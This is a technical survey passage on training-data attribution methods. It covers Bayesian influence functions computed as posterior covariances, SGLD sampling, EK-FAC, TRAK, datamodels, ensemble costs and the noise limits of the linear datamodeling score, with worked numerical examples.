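For a Boltzmann distribution, one can reweight the samples instead of moving them. Removing the example multiplies the density at each θ by $e^{\beta \ell_k(\theta)/N}$, up to a constant, so each sample is weighted by this factor. Reweighting can represent a change in the odds between A and B if the sample includes models from both. To first order, it gives the covariance formula used in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

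## Influence as a covariance under the posterior

The Bayesian influence function estimates a training example's effect from posterior samples. It gives a first-order approximation to reweighting those samples, so it doesn't require computing a Hessian or differentiating through training.

Suppose the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior $p(\theta)$ by $e^{-\ell_i(\theta)}$ for every example i. Giving each example a weight $w_i$ changes the posterior to

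$$p_w(\theta) = \frac{p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int p(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i \ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

With every weight at 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and setting $w_k$ to 0 removes example k. Let $\mathbb{E}_w[m]$ be the average of the measurement m over this distribution. Differentiating the numerator with respect to $w_k$ brings down a factor of $-\ell_k$, and so does differentiating Z. The quotient rule then gives

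$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}_w[m]}{\partial w_k}\bigg|_{w=1} = -\mathbb{E}[m\,\ell_k] + \mathbb{E}[m]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_k] = -\mathrm{Cov}(m, \ell_k).$$

This is the Bayesian influence function. The derivative gives the effect of increasing the example's weight. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the posterior average changes by approximately $+\mathrm{Cov}(m,\ell_k)$. If m is a test loss, the loss on a helpful example tends to be high at the same parameters as the test loss. Without that example, the posterior gives those parameters more probability, and the average test loss rises.

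A posterior average is a single number, so removing training data changes it by a single number, and the only noise in measuring that change is sampling error.

### A worked example

In a simple example, ten numbers have a mean of 2, and one of them is 5. If we model them as normal with an unknown mean θ, a standard deviation of 1 and a flat prior on θ, the posterior for θ is normal with mean 2 and variance 0.1. The loss on the value 5 is $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2$ plus a constant. Its covariance with θ is −0.30, so the formula predicts that removing the value lowers the posterior mean by 0.30. The exact change is −0.33, because the other nine numbers average 1.67.

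The formula applies to any average over the posterior. For instance, the effect on the variance of θ can be found from the covariance of $\ell_k$ with $(\theta - 2)^2$.

| Quantity | With the value 5 | Without it | Exact removal effect | Covariance formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | 2.000 | 1.667 | −0.333 | −0.300 |
| Variance of θ | 0.100 | 0.111 | +0.011 | +0.010 |
| Average loss on a test value of 2 | 0.050 | 0.111 | +0.061 | +0.005 |

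The formula gives a poor estimate in the last row. The test loss is lowest at θ = 2, so its gradient there is zero and the ordinary influence function predicts no change. The covariance captures the small increase caused by the wider posterior. It misses the much larger increase that comes from the shift in the mean and is proportional to the square of that shift. The Bayesian influence function therefore accounts for more of the loss's shape than the ordinary one, but it is still a first-order estimate in the example's weight.

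A second-order formula reduces the error. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, gives the second derivative as a three-way version of the covariance. For a single removal, it adds

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - \mathbb{E}[m])\,(\ell_k - \mathbb{E}[\ell_k])^2\big].$$

With this term, the predictions become −0.33 for the mean and +0.05 for the test loss. The formula also has a term for each pair of removed examples, so it can represent interactions that a sum of individual scores leaves out.

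### Origins in Bayesian robustness

The identity is much older than its use in data attribution. Statisticians who study Bayesian robustness want to know how far a conclusion depends on the choice of prior and model. *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes* (Giordano, Broderick and Jordan, 2017) states the general result that the derivative of a posterior average with respect to any model setting, including an example's weight, is a posterior covariance. The paper traces versions of the theorem to Diaconis and Freedman in 1986 and to several later papers. It also shows that reweighting the samples and then differentiating the weights gives the same estimate as the sample covariance.

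Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, use the covariances differently, to estimate how much a posterior average would vary across newly collected datasets. They multiply each example's covariance by N and take the variance of the results. This needs only one run of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples a posterior through a long series of random steps. They prove that the estimate is accurate for large datasets if the number of parameters stays fixed, and argue that it generally isn't if the number of parameters grows with the data. Their argument is about the variance estimate, not individual scores, but it is a reason for caution with neural networks, which often have more parameters than training examples.

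Iba studies the matrix of covariances between the log-likelihoods of all pairs of examples. This matrix is symmetric, so the score for the effect of example i on the loss of example j equals the score for the effect of j on the loss of i. The calculation doesn't require either example to have been in the training data.

For small statistical models, the formula predicts the effect of removing a single observation very well. *PosCoSeA* (Ohkubo and Iba, 2026) simulated 100 datasets at each of three sizes, from 50 to 200 observations, fitted a logistic regression with group effects, and refitted it with each observation removed in turn. The mean rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.978 and 0.983, even though Ohkubo and Iba deliberately fitted a model that ignored some of the variation in the data. Agreement was weaker for a model of animal counts with hidden population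 sizes, and they think this may be partly due to sampling error.

The formula was also applied to a survey of Swiss tits at 263 sites. A single fit took 1.2 hours, so refitting without each site in turn would take about 13 days. According to the formula, removing a single site would change the estimated national population by less than 1% for roughly 80% of the sites, and by about 4% to 6% for each of the five most influential.

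The correlations in the simulations are far higher than the 0.40 that *LoRIF* reports for leave-one-out effects in language models. A sampler can cover the posterior of a small model thoroughly, and two long runs will agree on its averages. The main difficulties with neural networks are sampling the posterior and deciding whether it is the right target.

### Dividing an example out of the posterior

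Because the posterior is a product with one factor per example, removing an example means dividing by its factor. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu et al., 2023) starts from models in which this division reduces to subtraction. In the ten-number example, the posterior has a precision (the inverse of its variance) of 10, and its precision times its mean is 20. Removing the value 5 subtracts 1 from the first number and 5 from the second. This leaves 9 and 15, so the exact new mean is 15/9, or about 1.67.

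Most models don't allow exact subtraction. Nickl and colleagues extend the idea using the Bayesian learning rule, which expresses algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam as updates to an approximate posterior $q_t$. If $\lambda_t$ are the numbers that describe $q_t$ and M is the set of removed examples, the memory-perturbation equation estimates the change as

$$\hat\lambda_t^{\,\text{without } M} - \lambda_t = \rho \sum_{j \in M} \tilde g_j(\lambda_t).$$

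Here ρ is the learning rate and $\tilde g_j$ is the natural gradient of example j's average loss, a gradient adjusted for the geometry of the distributions. The equation applies at any step, so it gives scores during training as well as at the end. The equation reduces to the influence function when the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters, with the inverse Hessian of the summed loss as its covariance.

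For linear regression, the equation also shows that removing an example changes the prediction for that example by the prediction error times the variance of that prediction when the example is left out. In the ten-number case, the change is −3 × 1/9, or −0.33. The covariance formula uses the variance with the example included, which gives −3 × 1/10, or −0.30.

Nickl and colleagues tested the scores on a ResNet-20 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. A leave-one-out estimate calculated from the training data alone followed the test loss during training. This supports the scores in aggregate but doesn't test whether any particular image's score is right.

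### Influence on uncertainty alone

The entropy score of Tailor and colleagues also applies to whole subsets of the training data. For a test input, they define the information loss of a subset S as

$$\mathcal{H}[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - \mathcal{H}[f_* \mid D],$$

where $f_*$ is the model's underlying output for that input, before label noise, and $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy.

A trained network's output is fixed, so it has no uncertainty to measure. Tailor and colleagues therefore build their Gaussian process from the network's gradients at the trained parameters, and treat classification as a regression problem. In the ten-number example, removing any single value, including the outlying 5, raises the entropy of θ by $\tfrac12\ln(10/9)$, or 0.053 nats. The score for a single example has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the example is helpful or harmful.

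The definition handles duplicates, which additive scores can get wrong. Suppose the prior has a precision of 1 and two identical documents each add 1. Removing one document raises the entropy by 0.20 nats, and removing both raises it by 0.55, more than twice as much.

The most informative subset is hard to find because there are so many subsets and information loss doesn't have the diminishing returns that make picking examples one by one reliable. Tailor and colleagues replace information loss with information gain, the reduction in entropy from training on the subset alone. The two agree to leading order when label noise is large. Picking examples one by one then achieves at least 63% of the best possible information gain. However, adding a second copy of a document already in the subset increases information gain only a little, so information gain doesn't measure what would happen if both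 copies were missing.

### A posterior around one trained network

Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use a local posterior around the trained parameters $\theta^*$ instead:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta^*\|^2\Big).$$

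As before, L is the mean training loss and β is the inverse temperature, with β = N for an ordinary posterior. The quadratic penalty replaces the prior, and a larger γ keeps the samples closer to $\theta^*$. The removal effect is now approximately $\frac{\beta}{N}\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma(m,\ell_k)$. The factor β/N changes the size of the scores but not their ranking.

The samples come from SGLD, the noisy version of gradient descent. With step size s and mean loss $L_B$ on a random batch, each step is

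$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{s}{2}\Big(\beta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t) + \gamma(\theta_t - \theta^*)\Big) + \text{normal noise with variance } s.$$

The estimate takes three steps:

1. Start several chains at $\theta^*$ and run SGLD in each.
2. At every sampled set of parameters, calculate the loss on each training example and each test example. The list of losses for one example is its loss trace.
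3. Calculate the covariance between the trace of each training example and that of each test example.

For a language model, the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so the same traces give a covariance for every pair of tokens. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between "She" and the French "elle", and between "3" and "three". They compare tokens by correlation because examples with highly variable losses can dominate the covariances. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) apply the same technique to security, flagging an input as anomalous if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted examples.

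The method is closely related to the damped influence function. If the local posterior is approximately normal, the leading term of the estimated removal effect is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^\top \Big(H + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} I\Big)^{-1} \nabla \ell_k,$$

which is the influence function with damping γ/β. The settings that Kreer and colleagues used imply very different amounts of damping:

| Experiment | β | γ | Implied damping γ/β |
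|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 on ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pythia-2.8B, token correlations | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| Pythia models, cost comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M on Wikipedia | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary posterior would have β = 47,500 instead of 200. Apart from the effect of the penalty, the sampled distribution is therefore much wider than that posterior. In directions where the curvature of the mean loss is well below γ/β, the penalty determines the spread almost entirely. If it did so in every direction, the score would reduce to the dot product of the two gradients, as in Grad-Dot. The settings therefore determine how close the method is to Grad-Dot or to the influence function.

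Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous way to choose β and γ, and that both help define the local posterior. Two teams using different values would therefore estimate different quantities, even if both sampled perfectly.

Kreer and colleagues also concede that sampling may be biased, because the usual guarantees for SGLD may not hold for neural networks. The CIFAR-10 experiment used four chains of 100 draws each. With plain SGLD at those settings, the penalty pulls the parameters back by only 5% per step, so successive draws are very similar. In flat directions, the 400 draws would contain about as much information on a covariance as 20 independent draws, and a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.2. Kreer and colleagues say that SGLD works better with adaptive step sizes, which would change this figure. In some of the language-model experiments,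 they sampled only the attention weights.

Starting every chain at the trained parameters causes another bias. The training loss is low there, so the losses on most examples probably rise together at first, which adds a positive covariance unless the early draws are discarded. No draws were discarded from the CIFAR-10 chains. This shared rise may partly explain why Kreer and colleagues noticed few strongly negative correlations on ImageNet, where they discarded ten draws per chain.

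### Tests by retraining

For the main test, Kreer and colleagues trained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They then trained 100 more models on random subsets and compared their losses on 10,000 test images with the predictions of four attribution methods. They repeated the procedure with five seeds. The local Bayesian influence function scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when the set of candidate training images was small and slightly lower, though within the margin of error, when it was large. Both methods beat TRAK and the simple product of gradients, although TRAK usually improves when averaged over several models and this test used only one.

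Two details make these scores hard to interpret. The attribution methods used a model trained for eight passes over the data, but the retrained models had only one pass. The printed LDS formula also calculates the correlation across test images within each subset, while the usual version calculates it across subsets for each test image. If the code follows the printed formula, a method could score well by identifying test images that are difficult for every model, without using any information about which training data were removed.

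The scores varied considerably between the five seeds, but EK-FAC, the local Bayesian influence function and the product of gradients gave consistent results within each seed. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Noise in the retrained models could also explain the variation, since each subset had only one run.

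The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on random halves of a set of 4,096 Wikipedia passages, again training 100 models. The mean LDS was 0.221 for EK-FAC, 0.198 for the product of gradients and 0.110 for the local Bayesian influence function. The 0.110 is the best result from a wide search over sampling settings, so it is probably optimistic. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the scores were stable across settings when they discarded the first 100 draws and the loss traces had settled.

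EK-FAC and the Bayesian method sometimes disagree about whether a training example helps or hurts. For a test picture of a lemon, the Bayesian scores imply that training pictures of oranges help, while EK-FAC implies that they hurt. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right at different levels of detail, because oranges may help the model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. Someone deciding whether to delete the oranges would have to retrain the model without them to measure their net effect.

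### Cost compared with EK-FAC

EK-FAC requires a lot of computation before it can score pairs of examples. It must first fit an approximation to the Hessian, which includes decomposing matrices for every layer. The fit for Pythia-2.8B took up 41 GiB of disk space. The Bayesian method has no such stage and works with any differentiable architecture. Besides the SGLD steps, it needs only one forward pass per example for each draw.

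Which method is faster depends on the task. On the small CIFAR-10 model, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method. Kreer and colleagues then compared the two on Pythia models of increasing size, scoring 400 training sequences against 18 prompts. For the largest models, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Much of the difference comes from EK-FAC's initial fit, which can be reused for later queries. Kreer and colleagues did no retraining at this scale, so the comparison shows which method is faster but not which is more accurate.

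With n training examples, q test examples and S draws, the Bayesian method needs S(n + q) forward passes. The Pythia comparison used 2,000 draws on 418 sequences, or 836,000 passes. Scoring an entire pretraining corpus with the same number of draws would mean processing the corpus 2,000 times, whereas many language models are trained on theirs only once. For large datasets, the method therefore needs a shortlist of candidates from another method that uses less compute.

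Even on CIFAR-10, evaluating 400 posterior draws on all 47,500 training images and 10,000 test images requires 23 million forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, this is equivalent to about 320 training runs, each making one pass over half the training images. Those runs would directly measure the effect of removing subsets, but they wouldn't provide a score for every image.

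### Whether repeated training samples the posterior

Kreer and colleagues expect their method to predict retraining if stochastic gradient training approximates Bayesian inference. They cite Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, and Mingard and colleagues (2021), *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*. The CIFAR-10 scores don't establish whether the approximation holds, because EK-FAC does about as well without sampling a posterior.

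*A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016) explains how the two can match. With a constant learning rate, the parameters first approach a minimum and then keep bouncing around it because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. With suitable settings, the distribution of these fluctuations approximates a posterior. In a direction with curvature c, where the gradients of single examples have variance $g^2$, the variances are approximately

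$$\text{training: } \frac{\eta\, g^2}{2Bc}, \qquad \text{posterior: } \frac{1}{Nc},$$

for a small learning rate η and batches of B examples. If $g^2$ is the same in every direction, a learning rate of $2B/(Ng^2)$ makes them equal everywhere. If gradients vary more in sharply curved directions, no single learning rate can match the posterior in all of them.

Most training runs also lower the learning rate towards the end. In the ten-number example, every run would then finish at θ = 2, so the distribution of trained models would be a single point. The posterior would still have a variance of 0.1, because it represents uncertainty from having only ten numbers, while the spread between trained models comes from the seed. Removing a value would raise the posterior's variance to 0.111 and leave the variance between runs at zero.

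With several minima the two can differ much more. Recall the loss $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, with minima at −1 and 1, and an example whose loss is θ. Removing this example from a dataset of 100 has the following effects on the average parameter, starting from zero:

| Method | Change in the average parameter |
|---|---|
| Repeated training from random starting points | 0.01 |
| Local posterior at either minimum, with a light penalty | 0.005 |
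| Full posterior, exact | about 0.76 |
| Full posterior, covariance formula | about 1.0 |

Removal barely changes how many training runs reach each minimum, but it multiplies the posterior odds of the right-hand one by $e^2$, which raises its posterior probability from 50% to 88%. Perfect sampling of the full posterior would therefore overstate the effect on repeated training by a factor of about 76. The gap may be smaller in a real network, but the example shows that removal can affect the posterior and repeated training differently even when both concentrate on the same minima.

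The local posterior is closer in this case because it ignores the balance between minima. If j labels the minimum, the full covariance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(m,\ell_k) = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Cov}(m,\ell_k \mid j)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_j\big(\mathbb{E}[m\mid j],\, \mathbb{E}[\ell_k \mid j]\big).$$

The first part averages the covariances within each minimum, and the second comes from differences between minima. A local posterior estimates the covariance within the minimum that a particular training run reached. On CIFAR-10, with γ = 10,000, the penalty keeps each parameter's standard deviation to about 0.01 or less unless the loss curves downward, so the chains are unlikely to reach a network trained from another seed.

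The scores therefore describe the neighbourhood of one trained model. Running chains around several models trained from different seeds would average the scores over the minima that training reaches. This average would still not capture any change in how often training reaches each minimum, and neither do local shifts to trained models.

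## Averaging over ensembles and its cost

Researchers use an ensemble, a set of models trained or sampled separately, to find out what a training recipe does on average and not only around one trained model. Ensembles have three uses in attribution. Researchers retrain many models with and without some of the data to measure the true effect of removing it. They apply an attribution method to several models and average the scores. They also fit a statistical predictor to the results of many retrained models, without using gradients.

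### How many runs it takes to measure one effect

Suppose that a measurement has standard deviation σ between runs, and that removing an example shifts its mean by δ. With n independent runs in each condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5% level reports an effect when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To succeed in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the test needs a true effect of 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives

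$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The example in the five-run table, with a mean effect of 0.02, would need about 206 runs per column. The 105 runs calculated earlier would detect it only about half the time. A single example in a large dataset may have a much smaller effect. These are the numbers for a standard deviation of 0.05 and an effect of 0.001:

| What the experiment removes | Runs per condition |
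|---|---|
| One example, independent seeds | 39,200 |
| One example, matched runs with a correlation of 0.9 | 3,920 |
| One example, matched runs with a correlation of 0.99 | 392 |
| One example from a dataset ten times larger, independent seeds | 3,920,000 |
| 100 examples whose effects add up | 4 |
| 100 examples with effects of random sign | 392 |

Matching runs by seed reduces the noise, because the variation they share cancels when their results are subtracted. A correlation of ρ between matched measurements multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. Matching doesn't change the average effect being estimated, because the mean difference is the same however the runs are paired. If training amplifies small changes, the correlation can be low, and matching then helps less.

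The row for a larger dataset assumes that the effect of one example shrinks as 1/N while the noise between runs stays the same. The number of runs needed then grows as N². If each run also takes time proportional to N, the total computation grows as N³.

Removing a group of examples makes the effect larger without adding noise. If 100 effects of 0.001 add up to 0.1, the formula gives four runs per condition. A t-test needs about six because it must also estimate the noise. If the effects have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically only ten times a single effect. In either case, the experiment measures the total effect, not each example's share.

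### Fitting a predictor to retrained models

Removing one example at a time is inefficient because each run provides information about only one example. If each model instead trains on a random half of the data, every run helps estimate every example's effect. About half the models include any given example, so its estimated effect is the difference between the average measurements of the models trained with it and those trained without it.

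Detecting an effect of 0.001 for one example with 80% power would take a total of 78,400 models if the standard deviation is 0.05. The same number would almost suffice for all the examples at once, but the other examples in each half add some variation. If training noise has 3.43 times the variance of this extra variation, as Vary and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, the total rises to about 101,000 models.

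Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, developed this design into a method of prediction. For a given test input, a datamodel predicts the measurement from a list of which training examples were present. In its linear form, it has one weight per training example. If $x_i$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the examples in subset i, and $m_i$ is the measurement of the model trained on that subset, the weights w minimise

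$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w^\top x_i - m_i\big)^2 + \kappa\sum_k |w_k|.$$

The second term is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few training examples. Predictions were worse with 300,000 models and no penalty than with 10,000 models and the best penalty.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin, which is the score a classifier gives the correct class minus the highest score it gives any other class. They trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the same networks for every test image. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one A100 GPU, or about 59 GPU-days in total. If training on the full dataset takes twice as long, measuring a single example's effect of 0.001 with independent seeds would take about 31 GPU-days.

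Ilyas and colleagues tested the datamodels by comparing their predictions for new subsets with averages over 100 models trained on each subset. The linear correlation was above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, so differences in difficulty between images raise it, but the relationship was also strong for the individual images they plotted. They then used the datamodels to predict the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 training images, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. For around half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images would cause a misclassification.

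These tests cover groups. With its sign reversed, a single weight approximates the average effect of removing an example from models trained on half the data, which can differ from the effect of leave-one-out retraining on the full dataset. Suppose two training images are identical and either one is enough to raise the margin by 1. Removing one copy from the full dataset has no effect. In a random half, the other copy is missing about half the time, so the average effect of removing the first is −0.5. Both copies therefore get positive weights in the datamodel, which may suit someone tracing the source of a prediction but is wrong for someone planning to delete only one.

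Fitted datamodels can still serve as a check on methods that need less compute. *GRASP* (2026) tests attribution on a 50-million-parameter language model. It fits datamodels directly to retraining results and uses them as a supervised reference.

### Averaging an estimator's scores

An attribution method that uses gradients can score every training example from one model, but the scores vary from model to model. If a score has variance v between models and its average differs from the true mean effect by a bias b, the mean squared error of an average over K independent models is

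$$b^2 + \frac{v}{K}.$$

Averaging over K models divides the variance by K and leaves the bias unchanged. In the earlier example with minima at −1 and 1, the influence function gives 0.005 for every run, half the true mean effect of 0.01. If the estimates also had a standard deviation of 0.02, the typical error would be about 0.021 with one model and 0.007 with 16, and adding more models could not reduce it below the bias of 0.005.

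*TRAK* made averaging part of the method. It treats the network as approximately linear in its parameters near the trained model, which turns classification into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. Random projection shortens each gradient from millions of numbers to a few thousand. For test input z and K models, the score before a final step that sets small values to zero is

$$\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} \phi_j(z)^\top(\Phi_j^\top\Phi_j)^{-1}\Phi_j^\top\right)\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K} Q_j\right).$$

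Here $\phi_j(z)$ is the projected gradient for the test input under model j, and the rows of $\Phi_j$ are the projected gradients for the training examples. The matrix $\Phi_j^\top\Phi_j$ replaces the Hessian, and $Q_j$ contains, for each training example, one minus the probability that model j assigns to the correct label. Each model trains on a random subset of the data, partly to handle duplicates better.

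The paper compared TRAK with datamodels, giving the total time on one A100 GPU, including training:

| Data | TRAK: models | Minutes | LDS | Datamodels: models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs only | 5 | 3 | 0.203 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
| QNLI, question answering | 10 | 640 | 0.416 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
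| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |

TRAK reached a higher LDS than datamodels with 125 to 275 times less computing time. Datamodels can overtake it with enough models, and the CIFAR-10 row uses only 5,000 of them, compared with 300,000 in the original work. The two methods also score individual examples quite differently. On CIFAR-10, among training images with a nonzero datamodel weight, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.19 with 20 models in the TRAK ensemble and 0.26 with 100. Methods can therefore predict the results for subsets about equally well even when their rankings of the examples differ considerably.

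Averaging has a predictable effect on the LDS. Let c be the variance of a single model's predictions due to noise, divided by the variance of the predictions that an infinitely large ensemble would make. Then

$$\rho_K = \frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+c/K}},$$

where $\rho_K$ is the linear correlation with K models. The limit $\rho_\infty$ depends on the estimator's bias, and more models can't raise it. If a single model's scores are almost entirely noise, five models multiply the correlation by nearly √5, or 2.24. On the cats and dogs, TRAK scored 0.096 with one model and 0.203 with five, a factor of 2.1. By this formula, almost all of the variation in a single model's TRAK predictions was noise.

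Vary and colleagues use the same formula to forecast how much a larger ensemble would help. They estimate c from the differences between a few models' predictions. Forecasts from two models, or five for TRAK on CIFAR-10, were within 0.008 of the measured LDS for larger ensembles. A researcher can therefore judge whether more models would be worthwhile before training them.

An average also discards information about the spread of outcomes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe ensembling in earlier work as a heuristic for managing randomness. They instead keep each model's predicted shift separate, which requires no extra training.

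### Cheaper ensembles

Training takes most of the computation in a large ensemble. *TRAK* found that several checkpoints from one run can replace some of the separate runs. With 100 checkpoints in total on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.355 when each came from its own run, 0.350 when they came from ten runs and 0.329 when they came from five. Shortening each run also saved computation but reduced accuracy more. In a separate comparison, stopping after 10 passes over the data instead of 25 lowered the LDS from 0.308 to 0.265.

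*Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed two other ways to get many models from a few training runs. One is a dropout ensemble, which trains a few models and computes attribution scores with each one repeatedly, switching off a different random tenth of the units in certain layers each time. With TRAK, five models with dropout beat 25 without it on small image datasets. For a music-generating transformer, one model with dropout beat ten without it.

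Dropout saves training time and storage, but each version of the model normally needs its own gradients for the whole dataset. Deng and colleagues found that they could apply dropout only when calculating the label probabilities in Q and take the gradients from the original models. This roughly halved scoring time, with similar accuracy.

A LoRA ensemble instead fine-tunes several sets of added matrices on a shared base model, each on a random half of the data. On the music transformer, one base model with three sets of added matrices matched five separate models. It required 78.4% less training time, 60.5% less scoring time and 79.6% fewer stored parameters.

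These experiments used only 5,000 training examples each, and the LDS came from 50 subsets with one retrained model per subset. They support the claim that cheap ensembles can match larger ones on the LDS, but not that their members vary in the same way as separately trained models. Every dropout version of a network inherits the same starting parameters and batch order. If $v_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between training runs and $v_{\text{mask}}$ the additional variance between dropout versions of one network, then I trained models with D versions each leave a variance of

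$$\frac{v_{\text{run}}}{I} + \frac{v_{\text{mask}}}{ID}.$$

Increasing D reduces only the second term. One trained model could outperform ten only if dropout also changed what the estimator measures, perhaps by smoothing out features specific to one network, or removed noise from another source, such as random projection. Either would help predict the mean effect. A dropout ensemble still can't show how much a measurement varies between seeds, so it can't replace separate training runs for estimating variance influence.

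### The noise ceiling

Noise in the retrained models limits the LDS in the same way as noise in the scores. It is independent of a method's predictions, so it adds to the variance of the measured outcomes without changing their covariance with the predictions. Under Vary and colleagues' formula, a perfect method would have an expected linear correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where λ is again the ratio of training noise to true variation and R is the number of runs per subset. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, this ceiling rises from 0.48 with one run per subset to 0.77 with five and 0.92 with 20. The *TRAK* experiment on CIFAR-10 used five runs per subset and had a score of 0.271. If the same λ applied there, the score would be about 0.35 without training noise.

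The ceiling falls when the test removes less data. Suppose λ is 3.43 when the test removes random halves, and the examples' effects are additive. Removing a random 1% makes the variance of the true outcomes about 25 times smaller than removing a random half, so λ rises to about 87. The ceiling would then be about 0.11 with one run per subset and 0.23 with five.

Averaging more runs raises the ceiling but leaves fewer subsets for the same budget. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead:

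1. Train at least two models on each subset.
2. Estimate the noise variance from the differences between models trained on the same subset.
3. Divide the noise variance by R and subtract it from the variance of the subset averages.
4. Use the result as the variance of the true outcomes when calculating the correlation.

The error of the corrected score provably falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the total number of retrained models. For plain averaging, the proven bound falls only as $1/n^{1/3}$, even with the best choice of R. Using eight times as many models would cut the first bound by a factor of 2.8 and the second by a factor of 2. In practice, two runs per subset reproduced the usual five-run LDS with 2.1 to 5.2 times fewer retrained models. On CIFAR-10, the two-run correction also had less bias than plain averages over 20 runs.

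A second correction deals with the small number of subsets, which biases the usual rank correlation. It combines that correlation with Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

Both corrections improve the estimate of how well a method predicts across many subsets. They don't make any single measured outcome more precise, so measuring one small effect still takes 39,200 runs.

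### Single-run methods and the costs compared

*MAGIC* avoids the noise ceiling by fixing the seed. It divides prediction error into a reducible part, the gap between the prediction and the expected outcome, and an irreducible part caused by training randomness. Fixing the starting parameters and batches reduces the irreducible part to zero. In tests that removed random subsets of 1% of the data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97.

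The test gives MAGIC an advantage because it measures predictions about one run, while methods such as TRAK are designed to predict average behaviour. Their low scores don't show that they predict averages badly. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which can mean modifying the training recipe.

The following table summarises what each approach requires. The LDS values come from different tests, so they don't rank the methods.

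| Approach | Models to train | Further computation | Reported LDS | Effect it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 5,000 on CIFAR-10; 300,000 in the original work | One regression per test input | 0.199 with 5,000 models | Average over models trained on random halves |
| Full ensemble, TRAK | 20 on CIFAR-10 | Gradients for every example and model | 0.271 | Approximate average over runs |
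| Dropout ensemble | 5 in place of 25 | Gradients or forward passes for every dropout version | Above that of 25 separate models | Approximate average over a few runs |
| LoRA ensemble | 1 base model and 3 fine-tuned versions in place of 5 models | Gradients for every version | Similar to that of 5 separate models | Approximate average around one base model |
| SGLD draws | 1 | Noisy gradient steps, and a forward pass for every example and draw | 0.110 on Wikipedia text, against 0.221 for EK-FAC | Average near one trained model |
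| Single run, MAGIC | 1 | One differentiation through training per test input | 0.96 on CIFAR-10, with 1% removed and a fixed seed | One particular run |

The approach that needs the least compute depends on the number of test inputs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* recommends SGLD for few queries or for scores between individual tokens, and EK-FAC for many queries. MAGIC is efficient for explaining a single output, but explaining all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 10,000 differentiations, each requiring at least as much compute as a training run. The 5,000 datamodel runs or 20 TRAK models cover the whole test set.

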